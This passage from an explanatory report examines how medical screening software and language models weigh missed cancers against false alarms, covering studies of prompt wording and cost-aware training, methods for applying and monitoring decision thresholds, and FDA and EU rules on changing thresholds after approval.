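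The R that a model applied when given no instructions also varied with its reasoning level. A hospital that switches to a faster setting to save money could therefore unintentionally change how the system weighs errors.

Interpreting the recovered R also requires checking the model's calibration, which was mostly poor. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% to patients whose real risk is 40%, and refers everyone at or above 10%. Its recovered R is 9, which suggests caution, but measured by the patients' real risk, its threshold corresponds to an R of only 1.5.

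### Sensitivity to wording

Liu and colleagues tested four older open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model read eight facts about each of 768 women and answered "high" or "low" for the risk of diabetes. The prompts specified the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms, using 11 ratios from 1:20 to 20:1 in three equivalent phrasings.

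The main measure was how strongly the model favoured "high" over "low", in log-odds. Raising the weight of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should increase this number, and raising the weight of a false alarm by the same amount should reduce it. The table shows some of the average changes. The original wording compared the "cost" of a false negative with that of a false positive, and the alternative said how many times "more serious" one error was than the other.

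| Model | Wording | Missed case becomes costlier (should rise) | False alarm becomes costlier (should fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | "More serious" | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Qwen 32B | Original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen 32B | "More serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 7B | Original | +0.27 | +0.27 |

Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing shifted the right way both when missed cases were given more weight and when false alarms were. Both used a larger model and the original wording, and in them the results for 78% and 85% of patients also followed roughly the right order across the ratios. Qwen 7B shifted towards "high" whenever the number got bigger, whichever error it referred to. With the "more serious" wording, Qwen 32B shifted the wrong way for all but two of the 768 women as missed cases were given more weight. Even a prompt that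 described the two errors as equally bad shifted all four models towards "low".

Liu and colleagues could recover the patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as well as ordinary classifiers predict it. They could also tell from that activity which error the prompt treated as worse, though differences in the prompts' wording made this easy. In most cases, the models still failed to combine these two pieces of information correctly in their answers.

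Liu and colleagues tested whether thresholds moved in the right direction and fell in the right order, but not whether they moved by the right amount. If R rises tenfold, the threshold should fall by a specific amount, and a model can lower it far too little while still moving in the right direction. The triage study measured the amount by recovering R, and found that the Claude models moved too little. Liu and colleagues also allowed only one-word answers, with no reasoning. Their results are a good reason to test small models before using them this way, but are weak evidence about the larger reasoning models in the triage study.

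### Three ways to apply R

The hospital can take the program's probability and apply the threshold itself, outside the model. The rule is then exact, visible and easy to change. If the probabilities are consistently off, the hospital can instead choose the cut-off that gives the lowest weighted number of errors on locally reviewed cases, as the triage study did. This works only while the program still ranks patients well and its scores keep the same meaning. Reviewing enough cases can also be expensive, since at a prevalence of 0.6% it takes about 17,000 people to find 100 with cancer. Language models may also give only round numbers. If a model outputs 1% or 2% but nothing in between, every R from about 50 to 99 leads to the same decisions.

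Telling the model in the prompt how much worse one error is than the other requires no training and no access to the model's probabilities. But it works only if the model adjusts its decisions in proportion to the stated ratio, and a hospital can find that out only by trying several ratios and phrasings. The instruction can also change the model's probability estimate, even though the patient is the same.

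In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured that last effect and tried to train it away. They tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from 20 fields, including medicine and finance. Each model first gave a probability without seeing any costs. It then saw the same case with one of five cost pairs, presented in eight ways, and gave a probability and a decision. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Their probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation once they saw the costs.

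The researchers then trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. Training on short answers cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points. Training on worked calculations reduced contradictory decisions to under 2% for the three strongest models, as long as the costs appeared in a familiar form. What the models learned carried over well to new fields but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When an entire type of presentation was new, three of the models did worse after training than they had before it with only a request to reason step by step.

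Training also made the models better at detecting missing costs. Before training, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases when answering directly. Afterwards, they did so in 85–99.7%. A hospital would want this because a system not given an R should request one instead of silently supplying its own. But the training preserved each model's original probability, even when it was wrong, so it made decisions more consistent without making the probabilities more accurate. It also used ratios of at most 10, far below those in cancer screening.

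Applying R outside the model is best wherever the software can give a usable probability, as most image-reading software can. A hospital can use a language model in the same way by asking for the probability in a separate query that does not mention how errors are weighed. A system with R trained into it needs retraining whenever R changes, as with the reward tables for skin cancer.

### Watching for drift

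A screening programme can detect much of what goes wrong from two numbers it already collects, the share of people flagged and the share of those flagged who turn out to have cancer. The table starts from setting A in the earlier programme and makes one change at a time.

| | Flagged per 10,000 | Share of flagged people with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 346 | 13.9% |
| Prevalence doubles to 1.2% | 392 | 24.5% |
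| False-alarm rate rises from 3% to 4% | 446 | 10.8% |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% | 334 | 10.8% |

The last two faults have the same effect on the share of flagged people who have cancer, but they differ in the number of people flagged. A rise in false alarms is easy to spot within 10,000 people. The fall in sensitivity is harder to confirm because a drop from 48 cancers found to 36 could easily be chance. Confirming it requires more people, along with either data on interval cancers or a re-reading of cleared images.

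The programme should also check calibration near the threshold, where errors affect decisions. Among 5,000 people with a stated risk of about 1.2%, 60 should have cancer, but chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 45 to 75. Even a check of this size can therefore only show that the software is using an R between about 65 and 110.

For a language model, the hospital can keep a fixed set of cases and recover R again after every update, change of prompt or change of reasoning level. This compares the model's decisions with its own probabilities, so it needs no patient outcomes, though checking the probabilities themselves does require them. Humpherys and Jones also suggest counting how often the most likely label and the full risk lead to different decisions, which needs no outcomes either. They want developers to monitor outcomes as well, and to repeat validation whenever the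 program, the population or the display changes.

### Changing a threshold after approval

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Moving the threshold changes sensitivity and specificity, so it may well require a new clearance. The manufacturer can avoid a new application if the FDA has already authorised a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out what the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime was still a draft in September 2026, as Humpherys and Jones note.

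The FDA has so far resisted looser rules. In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked it to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from review before sale, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification*. The agency refused in a letter of 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency suggested change control plans instead. In June, FDA (2026) issued a classification for radiology measurement software that comes with such a plan. The American College of Radiology (ACR) argued in its comments on the petition that accrediting the sites that use AI could add safeguards beyond the manufacturer's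 own. Accreditation would help with prevalence, which the hospital is in a better position to know than the manufacturer.

The EU has a similar principle. Under its medical device rules, the body that certified a device must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider of a learning system planned and documented at the first assessment.

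Both regulatory systems cover changes to the software, but the balance between errors can shift even when the software stays the same. If prevalence falls from 0.6% to 0.3% and the threshold doesn't change, sensitivity and specificity may stay as approved, but the R that would justify that threshold doubles. A change control plan could address this by holding R constant and letting the threshold move with prevalence, within limits on sensitivity and specificity that the manufacturer has tested.
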